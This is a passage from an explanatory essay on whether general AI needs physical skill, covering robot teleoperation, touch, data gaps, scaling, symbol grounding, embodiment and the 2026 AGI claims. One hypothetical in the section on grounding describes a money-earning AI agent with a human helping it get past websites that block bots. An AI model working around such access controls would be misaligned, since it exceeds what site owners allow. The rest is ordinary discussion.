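The cause is less clear when the operator fails. The robot's hand may have too few joints or too little strength, the operator may be unable to feel what the hand is touching, or the controls may be clumsy. Controls alone can make a large difference. In the same study, folding a towel took 157 seconds with the best control method and 234 seconds with a virtual-reality controller.

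*Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) describes a newer system, TeleDexter. Its developers claim that it lets operators move objects within a robot's hand as skilfully as people do, and that it can record tasks that earlier teleoperation systems could not. If they are right, some tasks seemed impossible for robot hands only because of the older controls.

The person may not be the best controller available, either. In *SAPS* (2026), thirteen people controlled a real robot, both alone and with a pretrained vision-language-action model. The system combined their commands with the model's in one of three ways. All three combinations succeeded significantly more often than the person alone, and more often than the model alone. The robot's body could therefore do more than either controller had shown alone. In simulation, only one of the three did significantly better than the person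 alone.

### Brooks on touch

When people can't do a task through a robot, the lack of touch is a likely reason. Brooks, a roboticist who had argued for starting AI with perception and movement, explains in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) why he thinks companies are training humanoids on the wrong data.

Brooks begins with the great successes of machine learning in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. He points out that in each case engineers had first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered, although people tend to say that the network learned everything from raw data. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep speech intelligible. Recordings, photographs and writing also existed long before machine learning, because people wanted to hear, see and read things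 at other times and places. But people have never had a common way to record a touch, send it to someone else and play it back.

Brooks's best evidence that vision alone is not enough for handling objects comes from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies human touch at Umeå University. In one video, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In another, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

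Figure and Tesla were planning to train their humanoids largely on video of people at work, which records none of this. Brooks called the idea that humanoids would match human manual skill within decades "pure fantasy thinking" and predicted that even minimally dexterous humanoids were more than ten years from profitable use. He has a commercial interest here, since his company sells wheeled robots to warehouses and has had to explain to investors why they aren't humanoids.

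Robot hands also still have hardware limits that no training data can fix. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, so most factory robots use two parallel fingers or suction cups. Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, notes that some robot hands have as many as 27 independent movements, slightly more than a human hand, and that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip. But these features are hard to combine in one hand, and the tiny sensors don't survive heavy use.

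Tinelli's commentary in *Robots That Work* recommends the essay to anyone who invests in humanoids or builds them. A more critical reply can argue that touch is evidently not necessary for every dexterous task. OpenAI's robot hand turned a block in 2018 without using its touch sensors. π0.7 works from pictures, text and joint angles, yet it can lock a filter into an espresso machine. Even the woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match.

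Figure's results challenge Brooks more directly, because the company did roughly what he had advised against. A year after his essay, it reported that pretraining on data of human behaviour had greatly raised its robots' success rate in unfamiliar homes. But the robots did chores such as folding towels. Brooks quotes an earlier explanation by his colleague Benjie Holson that folding is forgiving because it needs little force and only a simple pinch, and an error of a centimetre or more does no harm. The trials show that such data can help, but they give little evidence about whether robots trained on it could handle matches, buttons or keys.

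Experiments that include touch give Brooks some support. In *The Missing Touch* (2026), people teleoperated a robot to roll a peg, with and without a device that let them feel where the peg was pressing. Researchers then trained one policy on each set of demonstrations. The policy trained on demonstrations with touch needed 13 attempts to reach 12 successes, and the other needed 19. Chance could explain that difference, but the first policy was also significantly faster, and its movements were closer to those of a person using their own hands.

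People have also begun to record touch, which weakens the historical part of his argument. RH20T, a public collection, has more than 110,000 robot recordings that include force, sound and touch. *TouchBridge* (2026) describes a way to turn human demonstrations recorded with touch into robot training data. Policies trained on 60 of these demonstrations per task succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent for policies trained on 60 teleoperated ones, but the human demonstrations were seven times faster to record. This suggests that robots can learn from human touch data, but it doesn't show how much the touch data contributed.

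### The 100,000-year gap

A shortage of data is a common explanation for poor control in robots whose hardware is good enough. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to measure the shortage. He compared an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model with the largest reported set of teleoperated robot data, which amounted to about one year. He concluded that, at the current rate of collection, a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

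The sum is simple, but its use as a forecast depends on several assumptions:

- A robot needs as many hours of data as a language model. Children learn to handle objects in a few years, so this is not true of every learner, though it may be true of current methods.
- An hour of robot data teaches as much as an hour of reading. It could teach more or less, depending on how varied it is.
- Robots gain nothing from other data. In fact, vision-language-action models start with a network that has already learned from text and images.
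- People continue to collect data at the same rate.

The last assumption is the easiest to check. Growing from 1 year of data to 100,000 years would take about 17 years if the total doubled every year, or 5 if it grew tenfold every year. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites a 2025 blog post in which the company Generalist AI reported more than 270,000 hours of manipulation data. That is about 31 years of continuous recording, so by Goldberg's measure the gap had shrunk from 100,000-fold to about 3,200-fold.

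The survey also includes evidence that data from other sources can help train a model to control a particular kind of robot. In the first phase of training π0.5, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots working in homes, such as other kinds of robot and the web. The model could still control mobile robots in homes that were not in its training data.

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and he uses the 100,000-year figure to argue for a quicker route, not to predict the wait. He wants companies to first build robots that do one useful job reliably, using conventional engineering where learning falls short, and then use the data from that work to improve them. His example is Ambi Robotics, whose machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. He co-founded the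 company, so he has an interest in this strategy. He acknowledges that a robot doing one job collects data with little variety. According to The Robot Report, a companion article by other roboticists described a heated debate between supporters of more data and supporters of conventional engineering.

### Why simulation is not enough

Simulation could fill the gap with very little effort if it were accurate. *Physical AI* describes a project in which computers produced 780,000 simulated robot recordings in 11 hours, the equivalent of about 6,500 hours of human demonstration.

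Goldberg thinks simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but not for handling objects. A walking robot touches the world mainly with its feet. A hand that picks up a glass makes and breaks contact at several points, and the result depends on tiny deformations of the surfaces and on friction that varies across them. Engineers can hardly measure these properties, let alone simulate them accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass.

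OpenAI's cube experiment is consistent with this, since 13,000 years of simulated experience produced one skill with a modest success rate. But *Physical AI* cites a study in which fewer than 1,600 simulated examples trained a policy as well as 200 real ones did. The researchers had closely matched the simulated and real scenes for the study's four tasks, so other tasks may need far more simulated examples to replace each real one. According to the survey, simulated data has worked best where the outcome depends on the shapes and positions of objects.

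Goldberg is also sceptical of internet video. He estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but flat video does not give the exact path of each finger in three dimensions. Recording people specifically to train robots avoids part of this problem. In EgoMimic, people wore the same kind of camera as the robot, whose body was designed to resemble theirs. An hour of recording people gave about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from an hour of teleoperation, and an extra hour of human data improved the policy more than an extra hour of robot data.

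### Whether more robot data brings steady gains

In language models, more data reduces the error in a regular way known as a power law:

error = floor + b · N^(−β).

Here N is the amount of data, b and β are positive constants, and the floor is the error that no amount of data removes. If β were 0.3, each halving of the error above the floor would require ten times as much data, so reducing it to a quarter would require a hundred times as much.

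*Physical AI* cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers, which found that robots' performance generally follows power laws too. The meta-analysis combines very different tasks and measures, so experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. In one such study, policies for single tasks were trained on data that people had collected with handheld grippers. Performance in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in the training data. More demonstrations in the same places eventually stopped helping. Using this result, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train policies for two tasks that succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in new places with new objects.

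A general-purpose robot would need to learn thousands of tasks, and broad pretraining may reduce the data needed for each. In blind trials at the Toyota Research Institute, a pretrained model fine-tuned on a single task needed a third to a fifth as much data for that task as a model trained from scratch. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model's results were mixed.

Generalist AI reported that its models' errors fell as a power law over its 270,000 hours of data. Models of about a billion parameters stopped improving, while those of seven billion and above continued to improve. Nobody has independently reviewed the result, and the company measured how well the models predicted recorded movements, not how often a robot completed a job. A model that predicts movements better does not always complete more jobs. In robomimic, an older study, the version of a policy with the lowest prediction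 error succeeded significantly less often than the best version.

Precise work may have a limit that more data can't overcome. A simulation study fitted the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed success rate, N, with the formula

log N = m / (P − c) + n.

P is the tolerance, or the largest error the task allows, c is the finest precision the whole system can reach, and m and n are constants. As P approaches c, the number of demonstrations grows without limit. The table uses made-up values (m = 1 mm, n = 1 and base-10 logarithms) to show the effect of a better sensor that reduces c from 1 mm to 0.5 mm.

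| Tolerance of the task | Demonstrations needed, c = 1 mm | Demonstrations needed, c = 0.5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 32 | 25 |
| 2 mm | 100 | 46 |
| 1.5 mm | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1.25 mm | 100,000 | 215 |

A better sensor helps far more than extra data on precise tasks, but hardly matters on tasks that need little precision. In the study, adding a wrist camera or using a better expert for the demonstrations improved the limit on performance. So when a policy stops improving, the cause may be its sensors or the expert it learned from, even if it looks like a shortage of data.

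The evidence supports steady gains from more varied data and from pretraining followed by training on a specific task. It isn't yet enough to calculate reliably how much data a household robot would need.

### Twenty steps in a row

Even a small error rate becomes serious in a long task, because the chances of success multiply, as they did for the seven parts of the coffee errand. For a task with 20 steps, independent failures and no retries:

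- at 98 per cent per step, 0.98²⁰ is about 67 per cent;
- at 99 per cent, 0.99²⁰ is about 82 per cent;
- at 99.9 per cent, 0.999²⁰ is about 98 per cent.

The success rate per step can also be calculated from the rate for the whole task. If Figure's household chores had 20 equally difficult steps each, its reported success rate of 56 per cent would mean about 97.1 per cent per step. Raising the whole task to 99 per cent would require 99.95 per cent per step, a failure rate nearly 60 times lower. A robot that looks almost perfect in any single movement can therefore still be a long way from a useful product.

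Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a step succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Most of the experiments described here ran 10 to 40 trials per task.

Retries change the result a great deal. If a robot that succeeds at each step 98 per cent of the time noticed every failure and could try that step once more, it would complete 20 steps about 99 per cent of the time. If it noticed only half of its failures, the figure would be 81 per cent. Noticing that a cup is not quite in the gripper takes perception and judgement, so a robot can become more reliable without better motors. Retries don't help after a failure that can't be undone, such as dropping a glass.

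### Actuators, sensors and what else is missing

The claim that a purely cognitive definition of AGI leaves out only actuators and sensors is correct for some robot failures. A policy can't use a worn-out fingertip or detect a slip that no sensor records, and it would be odd to call either a cognitive defect.

But the claim is wrong when a model fails on a robot that a person can operate successfully. When people controlled them, RoboColosseum's humanoid could fold a towel and its robot dog could bring back a ball. The models lacked the ability to turn what the robots sensed into suitable movements, quickly and repeatedly. That ability is information processing, but a definition of AGI that excludes every physical task excludes it along with the motors.

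Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that any test with a real robot would partly measure the robot. Butter-Bench suggests giving a person and an AI the same robot, sensors and commands, and scoring the AI against the person, so that a weak motor would handicap both. The comparison would still favour whichever of them the controls suited better. Butter-Bench acknowledges that its controls were built for language models, but the people still scored higher.

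Butter-Bench's other failures were in planning a route round a wall and noticing that someone had left the room. Both are cognitive tasks on almost anyone's definition, and a simulated building could test them. A definition of AGI limited to cognitive tasks would cover these failures as long as its tests included such tasks.

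## The dispute over whether general intelligence requires physical skill

People who say that AGI must be able to make coffee may mean that a machine can't become intelligent without a body, that physical skill is part of intelligence, or that a definition of AGI is more useful if it includes physical tasks. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a machine might need a robot's body to learn what "heavy" means, then work entirely through text. Or intelligence might not require a body, but people might still want the definition to include housework because they want machines to do it.

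### The symbol grounding problem

The best-known argument that a machine needs a body to become intelligent starts from a puzzle about meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every unknown symbol is defined by more unknown symbols. An adult might just manage it, as code-breakers do, by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks this would be impossible for someone with no first language, and he puts a computer that only manipulates symbols in the same position.

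His proposed solution builds meaning up from the senses:

1. The system keeps copies of the shapes that objects cast on its sensors. By comparing copies, it can tell two horses apart.
2. It learns which features distinguish horses from everything it might confuse with them, such as donkeys.
3. It attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features.
4. It combines names it already understands to learn new ones. A system that can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then pick one out at first sight.

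Only some words therefore need a direct link to the senses. The four steps also require something like eyes but not hands, so they are a better argument for sensors than for physical skill. Harnad's own Total Turing Test, however, required both.

Language models have revived the problem. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field is "deeply divided" over whether such models understand what they read and write. One source of the division is a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns to predict their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them to the other. The person being deceived then writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so Bender and Koller expect it to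 fail.

A language model is trained on far more text than the octopus overheard, including advice from people who have encountered bears. In Phil's coffee experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded correctly to escaping gas, the kind of emergency the octopus was supposed to be unable to handle, although the model had never smelled gas. But it had photographs to work from, so its success doesn't show what can be learned from text alone.

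Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "grounding". *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. Perceptual grounding comes through the senses and movement, causal grounding through a reliable flow of information from the world, and social grounding through taking part in a community whose members give one another reasons. A model trained only on text has no perceptual grounding, but it may have some causal grounding, because people write that snow is white after seeing snow. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that grounding could require only the right patterns of words occurring together, provided the world caused those patterns in the right way.

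*A Categorical Analysis* takes the opposite view, that models rely only on links people have already made between words and the world, and lose some of those links when they invent facts. But most people's knowledge of Antarctica is secondhand too, and it is still knowledge. Unlike models, though, people have felt cold and seen ice, so they can connect what they learn about Antarctica with their own experience.

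### How much text can teach

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that all speakers share. Text contains the numbers and the relations between entries, but each person's senses have to supply the content. The closest human comparison to learning from text alone is people born blind, who learn from conversation what animals look like. Their knowledge matches sighted people's in most respects and differs most on colour.

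Text carries much less information than the senses do. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second and that the human senses take in about a billion. By those estimates, one second of sensation contains as many bits as nearly ten months of non-stop talking. The comparison exaggerates how much text leaves out, because most of what we see in one second is the same as in the second before.

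Models can still learn a surprising amount about sensation from people's words. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports people's ratings of how strongly the meanings of English words involve the senses and movement. GPT-4's ratings had the same broad structure, including which dimensions tended to go together, but reproduced some finer patterns only weakly. A definition of AGI that counts only cognitive tasks would test this knowledge about touch, but it might never test the separate ability to feel that a cup is slipping.

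### Grounding with and without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that an intelligent system needs grounding but deny that it needs a body. They treat any agent with four properties as intelligent, and argue that a purely digital agent could have them all:

- **Motivation.** The agent must rank some situations above others. For this, its symbols have to refer to something outside themselves, but that could be a file or a bank balance.
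- **Prediction.** Language models already predict text from statistical patterns, so this doesn't even need grounding.
- **Understanding of causes.** The agent must act and observe the results, as a program can when it edits code and runs it.
- **Learning from experience.** The agent needs feedback on which results are good. Programs have learned to play Go at a superhuman level from such feedback without a body.

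One proposed example is a language model on a server whose owner asks it to earn money. The model could sell code fixes, compare the income from different methods and keep notes in files. A cooperative human would transfer money and get past websites that block bots, but the model would have to come up with all the ideas.

The argument works better for intelligence than for *general* intelligence. A program that teaches itself Go arguably has all four properties, but it can only play Go. Ma and Narayanan describe intelligence as mastery of the agent's own environment, so an agent that operates only online doesn't need to understand falling cups to count as intelligent. But AGI has to match people across a wide range of tasks, and the dispute is over whether that range includes understanding falling cups.

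*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists, AI researchers and engineers, hypothesises that a body is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. It points out that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses and chimpanzees is continuous with our own. An agent that explores and changes its surroundings also gets meaningful rewards and punishments, which help it behave flexibly.

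The argument from known examples is weak by itself. Every agreed example of intelligence is also a living organism, but Ma and Narayanan reply that this doesn't prove an intelligent agent must be one. The argument from exploration is stronger because it gives the body a specific role, but an agent on the internet can explore too.

The two papers also define "embodiment" differently. Ma and Narayanan mean presence in the physical world, whereas Fellous and colleagues include simulated systems, as long as they have a body that interacts with the physics of their world. A simulated robot in a simulated kitchen is embodied only under the second definition, so both groups could accept that it might become intelligent. Their disagreement is about agents with neither a physical nor a simulated body, such as the one that sells code fixes.

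The two sides are even closer in practice. Ma and Narayanan concede that AI will probably achieve intelligence *first* through embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build, and that bodily experience may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition.

### What the models' abilities imply

Models trained mainly on text are good evidence against the strongest form of the embodiment hypothesis, because they acquired their abilities without moving anything. In an article for the University of California San Diego, Johnson reports that four researchers there think leading models already have the abilities of human experts, including gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.

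Fellous and colleagues write that language models may already be showing "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body may be the key to "actual" general intelligence. Telling the two apart requires a test that simulated intelligence would fail. The paper's list of crucial features, which includes rapid adaptation, learning and memory, suggests some candidates. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which shows that memory was a real weakness in 2025, but it isn't obvious that a machine needs a body to remember things.

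Physical tasks seem to support the hypothesis better. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could reliably put a block in a bowl with a robot arm but usually failed at a harder task. However, in RoboColosseum's tests, general-purpose models were competitive with models trained on robots' movements. If a lack of bodily experience were the main problem, the robot-trained models should have been far ahead.

Controlling a body also does not guarantee that a system connects words with the world. Xie and Alanwar tested this by giving robot policies instructions that conflicted with the visible scene. One policy did the right task in 97 per cent of trials in scenes where only the instruction identified the task. But in scenes where the layout had always been enough to identify the task during training, it never followed a changed instruction. Another model, π0.5, followed the changed instruction 28 per cent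 of the time. The first policy had learned to ignore the words when the layout was enough, which counts against Ma and Narayanan's assumption that embodiment brings grounding.

Some grounding can develop in systems without bodies. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) traced how information about the surroundings affected a model's choice of words. They found that parts of the middle layers gathered this information and used it to predict the next word, although the model was not explicitly trained to do grounding. The effect also appeared in another modern type of network, but not in an older one. This kind of grounding links a word to information about an object rather than to the object itself, so something still has to supply the information.

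The best test of whether grounding matters would compare models that differ only in their grounding. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* describes research that compares the concepts of text-only models with those of grounded models. If no difference can be measured, the reasoning goes, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. Most leading models now also train on images, so they are no longer clean examples of learning from text alone.

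A body may still greatly reduce the amount of data needed for learning. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, at least a thousand times fewer than a large language model. Seeing and handling things may be part of the reason people need so few, and inborn brain structure could be another. Neither explanation would show that a machine with far more text must fail.

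### The argument from paralysis

Even if a machine can become intelligent without a body, physical skill could be one of the abilities that make up intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) deny this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February. They answer yes to the question in their title, starting from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They add that we shouldn't demand that a machine do everything, since no individual person can.

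One reader's reply to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quotes the passage on bodies from the comment by Chen and colleagues. They say that we would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, as well as a brain kept alive in a vat. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who in his later life interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His paralysis did not reduce his intelligence, and they conclude that "Motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence."

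One reader, Will Conner, objects that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals, so he was nothing like a brain in a vat. Hawking had also grown up able to walk and use his hands, and he could still see and hear, so his life can't show that someone could become intelligent without ever having a working body.

The Irish writer Christopher Nolan is a better example for that purpose. He had severe cerebral palsy from birth and typed with a pointer strapped to his head, and his autobiography won a major literary prize. He had never had skilled hands, so his case is good evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on a history of physical skill. It doesn't settle whether intelligence depends on a history of sensation, because he had senses and felt the world through his body.

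Paralysis is imperfect evidence about AI because it differs from the problem that robots often have. Hawking's illness destroyed the nerve cells that drive the muscles, so he resembled a robot whose motors have failed. Existing robots often have motors good enough for a person to do the job by teleoperation, but not a policy good enough to do it autonomously. A closer human parallel is apraxia, in which brain damage takes away skilled movements even though the muscles still work. Most people wouldn't say that someone who could no longer use a key had lost their general intelligence. Apraxia is therefore better support than Hawking's paralysis for the view that general intelligence doesn't require physical skill.

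The argument that an ability is not part of general intelligence if people can lose it and remain intelligent would also exclude language, which nobody proposes removing from the definition of AGI. Xie and Alanwar cite studies of people with severe aphasia, who have largely lost language but can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about other people's minds. These cases show that a person can be intelligent without any one of several abilities, but not that the definition should leave those abilities out.

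### Other replies to the *Nature* comment

Chen and colleagues attribute the demand for a body to "anthropocentric bias", a tendency to treat human characteristics as the standard. Another reader of Daily Nous, Daniel Story, points out that their own definition also uses human abilities as the standard. If controlling a body is one of the core human cognitive abilities, the radio alien may be very intelligent and still not meet that definition. The alien could still qualify without this ability because the definition requires only "almost all" of them, but that argument doesn't depend on the charge of bias.

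In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects for a reason unrelated to bodies. He argues that we infer intelligence in people because we have no other explanation for their behaviour, but that we do have one for language models, since engineers designed them to predict tokens. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that this known mechanism can't fully explain what the system does.

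This standard seems too strict, because people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. The standard would also be no easier for a robot to meet, since engineers know how they trained its policy too. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that researchers do not understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems, which suggests that "predicting tokens" explains less than Vannacci assumes.

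The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises an older objection on Daily Nous. In principle, an enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible message could pass any typed test without being intelligent. This is a good reason not to define intelligence by output alone, but it doesn't favour physical tests. A robot could likewise make coffee by using an even larger table that lists the right motor command for every possible history of camera images.

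### Walking, planning and the Santa Fe group

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, suggest another reason to exclude basic physical skills. In everyday talk, we don't call a pigeon intelligent for finding its way home, or a person for learning to walk, because evolution gave these abilities to nearly every member of the species. The same reasoning would exclude learning to speak, although building machines that could hold a conversation was a central aim of AI for decades. But they also list embodiment among the ingredients of humanity's greatest achievements, together with language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness.

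Some physical knowledge is hard to separate from reasoning. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, observe that a system can't plan a route without knowing whether its body will fit under a beam or the floor will hold its weight. They also warn that anyone who excludes motor control as "mere robotics" could exclude vision and language in the same way, until only abstract planning was left. The first point shows that a planner needs facts about bodies, which it could be given in writing. The second is harder to answer, because definitions that include vision but exclude touch come with little explanation of why.

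Others doubt that any list of tasks could capture intelligence. In spring 2026, Melanie Mitchell and the neuroscientist John Krakauer brought together researchers to examine AGI from the perspective of cognitive science. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), Mitchell says that cognitive scientists think of intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks", and as including learning quickly from other people, working out how tasks fit together, and intervening in the physical world. Krakauer adds that curiosity-driven activities such as art and science are particularly hard to reduce to solving problems.

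If they are right, adding dishwashing to a benchmark would not fix it, because a robot could learn to wash dishes as narrowly as Deep Blue played chess. The group agreed that many discussions of AGI use a conception of intelligence that people who study natural intelligence don't necessarily focus on, but its members differed on some points. Cognitive scientists also learn about intelligence by giving people and animals tasks, so a broader conception would still need tasks, but better ones.

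### Choosing a useful definition

A definition can leave out physical skill for practical reasons, even if it is part of intelligence. The most obvious reason is that other skills are easier to measure. *Unsocial Intelligence* disputes this, saying that physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests than other tasks. That is true of writing the tests, since "fold this towel" is a clear instruction, but physical tests are harder to run. RoboColosseum needed paid operators at 124 sites for six weeks, whereas a researcher can give thousands of written questions to several models in an afternoon. The difference in time and expense is a good reason to run written tests more often, but not to conclude that they cover everything.

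The same paper argues that ranking mental tasks above physical ones is a value judgement, and that it influences the kinds of AI people build. Pothos and Widdows trace this preference back centuries. They write that by the 1600s, people taught Hooke's mechanics and Leibniz's calculus as science, but not Hooke's gear-cutting machines or Leibniz's mine pumps. They also think that schools' preference for written answers has affected how people pursue AI. If so, definitions of AGI favour cognitive tasks partly because of a preference that predates robots. This competes with Mitchell's explanation that robots' failures caused the narrowing.

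A better practical reason to leave physical skill out of the definition is that AI may have large effects before capable robots arrive. In a personal statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan compares the systems now in development to the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which can answer almost any question and act through software. He thinks they could give anyone the equivalent of a large virtual workforce. If governments and workers are supposed to use the term AGI to decide when to prepare, a definition that requires a robot able to clean a bathroom may lead them to start too late.

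This is a reason to have a name for cognitive automation, but the name doesn't have to be AGI. Kanan himself predicts that people will stop using the term and replace it with separate categories, because it now refers both to human-like intelligence and to systems that can do most economically valuable work.

The amount of work that is physical is a reason to include physical skill in the definition. Eight of the 22 jobs on Nilsson's list are mainly physical, and Karpathy guessed that work people could do from home makes up only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy. Neither figure measures how much work is physical. Counting occupations would not fully answer that either, because many jobs combine physical and cognitive work. A nurse lifts patients and writes notes, and a count of nurses doesn't show how much time each task takes.

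The share of work that is physical also changes as machines take over jobs. Pothos and Widdows cite figures from the economist David Autor showing that agriculture employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000. Machines replaced a great deal of physical labour without being intelligent, and people found other work. AI could shift people back towards physical work. Suppose half of all workers do desk jobs, AI takes over every one of them, and the workers move into care and construction. Nearly all human work would then be physical, so the same AI could do half of human jobs before the change and almost none afterwards. A definition of AGI based on a share of work therefore needs to specify the date of its list of jobs.

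Each side can accuse the other of changing the standard for general intelligence. Chen and colleagues suspect that people demand a body only when the candidate is a machine, while Karpathy sees dropping the physical requirement as a retreat from the original goal. History supports neither accusation in general, because both kinds of standard existed long before a language model could pass for a person. Turing proposed a purely conversational test in 1950, and Nilsson's 2005 employment test included manual jobs. The accusation is fair only against someone who changes their definition after seeing the results, and the simplest protection is to state in advance which tasks count.

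Tan and Jaiswal give another reason to include physical skill, which is that people would not be convinced without it. In 2023 they noted that few people claimed AGI had arrived, and predicted that most discerning researchers would not be fully convinced until a robot had succeeded for a long time in uncontrolled surroundings. The comment by Chen and colleagues shows that conversation and problem solving can be enough to persuade some experts, though four scholars aren't a majority.

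### Whether cognitive AGI would soon solve robotics

The choice of definition would hardly matter if physically skilled robots followed soon after cognitive AGI. One argument for expecting this is that designing a robot hand, writing a simulator and working out why a policy failed are all cognitive tasks, so a cognitive AGI could do them as well as a human engineer. Its owner could also run thousands of copies.

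The teleoperation experiments make this more plausible because they show that existing robots could do many more chores with better software. Project Fetch provides some evidence of how fast the software work could go. Claude Opus 4.7 did the set-up and some of the programming far faster than either human team. But it couldn't make the robot dog bring back the ball, and learning to do that seems to require trying things and seeing where the ball goes.

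Tan and Jaiswal are sceptical of this kind of hope. They write that researchers have worked on difficult intellectual abilities in the belief that "the rest of the problem" would then be simple, and that each time something important was still missing. This is a reason for caution, but earlier systems such as chess programs couldn't do robotics research, so their record is weak evidence about a system that could.

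A stronger objection is that some stages of the research can't go faster than the physical world. If a share p of the time goes on physical work, such as building parts and running trials, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p) / s).

| Share of time spent on physical work | Desk work 10 times faster | Desk work 1,000 times faster |
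|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 40% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 70% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

If physical work takes 40 per cent of a project's time, instant thinking would make the project at most two and a half times faster. The 40 per cent is an invented figure, and a clever AI could reduce the physical work by choosing more informative experiments or replacing some with simulation. It could also run trials in parallel. At a minute per attempt, one robot would need 50 hours to make the 3,000 flawless attempts that establish a step is 99.9 per cent reliable, but a hundred robots could finish in half an hour.

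Data may be a harder constraint. Goldberg thinks nobody can yet simulate the contact between fingers and objects accurately enough, so an AI might have to collect much of its experience with real hands. Children need only a few years of such experience, which shows that far more efficient learning is possible. A cognitive AGI might work out how to learn that efficiently, but nobody knows how much data it would then need.

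Fellous and colleagues argue that vision-language-action models "are not a silver bullet" for robotics because they work in discrete turns, while a robot needs continuous control, and because they are tied to particular hardware. The claim about hardware is too sweeping, since π0.7 folded shirts with arms for which it had no laundry data. The claim about control is stronger, because the same model revises its plan only two or three times a second. More broadly, they recommend designing the body and its controller together, with springs, soft materials and sensitive skin that make control easier. If they are right, better software for existing robots won't be enough, and researchers will have to build and test new bodies.

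Manufacturers would then have to build the robots. Rachman and colleagues give a projection of 82,000 humanoid shipments for 2026. If shipments reach that number and double every year afterward, the cumulative total will not pass 100 million until 2036, or 2033 if they triple every year. Shipments grew faster than this between 2024 and 2026, but from a very small base, and growth on that scale would need new factories and supplies of motors. A cognitive AGI could plan the factories, but building them would still take time.

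The importance of manufacturing depends on the definition of AGI. A single robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would pass the coffee test. Patel's ultimate definition requires AI to do almost any job as cheaply as a person, so meeting it would also require robots cheap enough to compete with a dishwasher's wages.

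## AGI claims and forecasts in 2026, with and without physical tasks

In September 2026, the heads of two companies suggested that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, a new model from OpenAI. Neither said which tasks they were counting.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as expecting that people would later date AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI's official account did not use the term.

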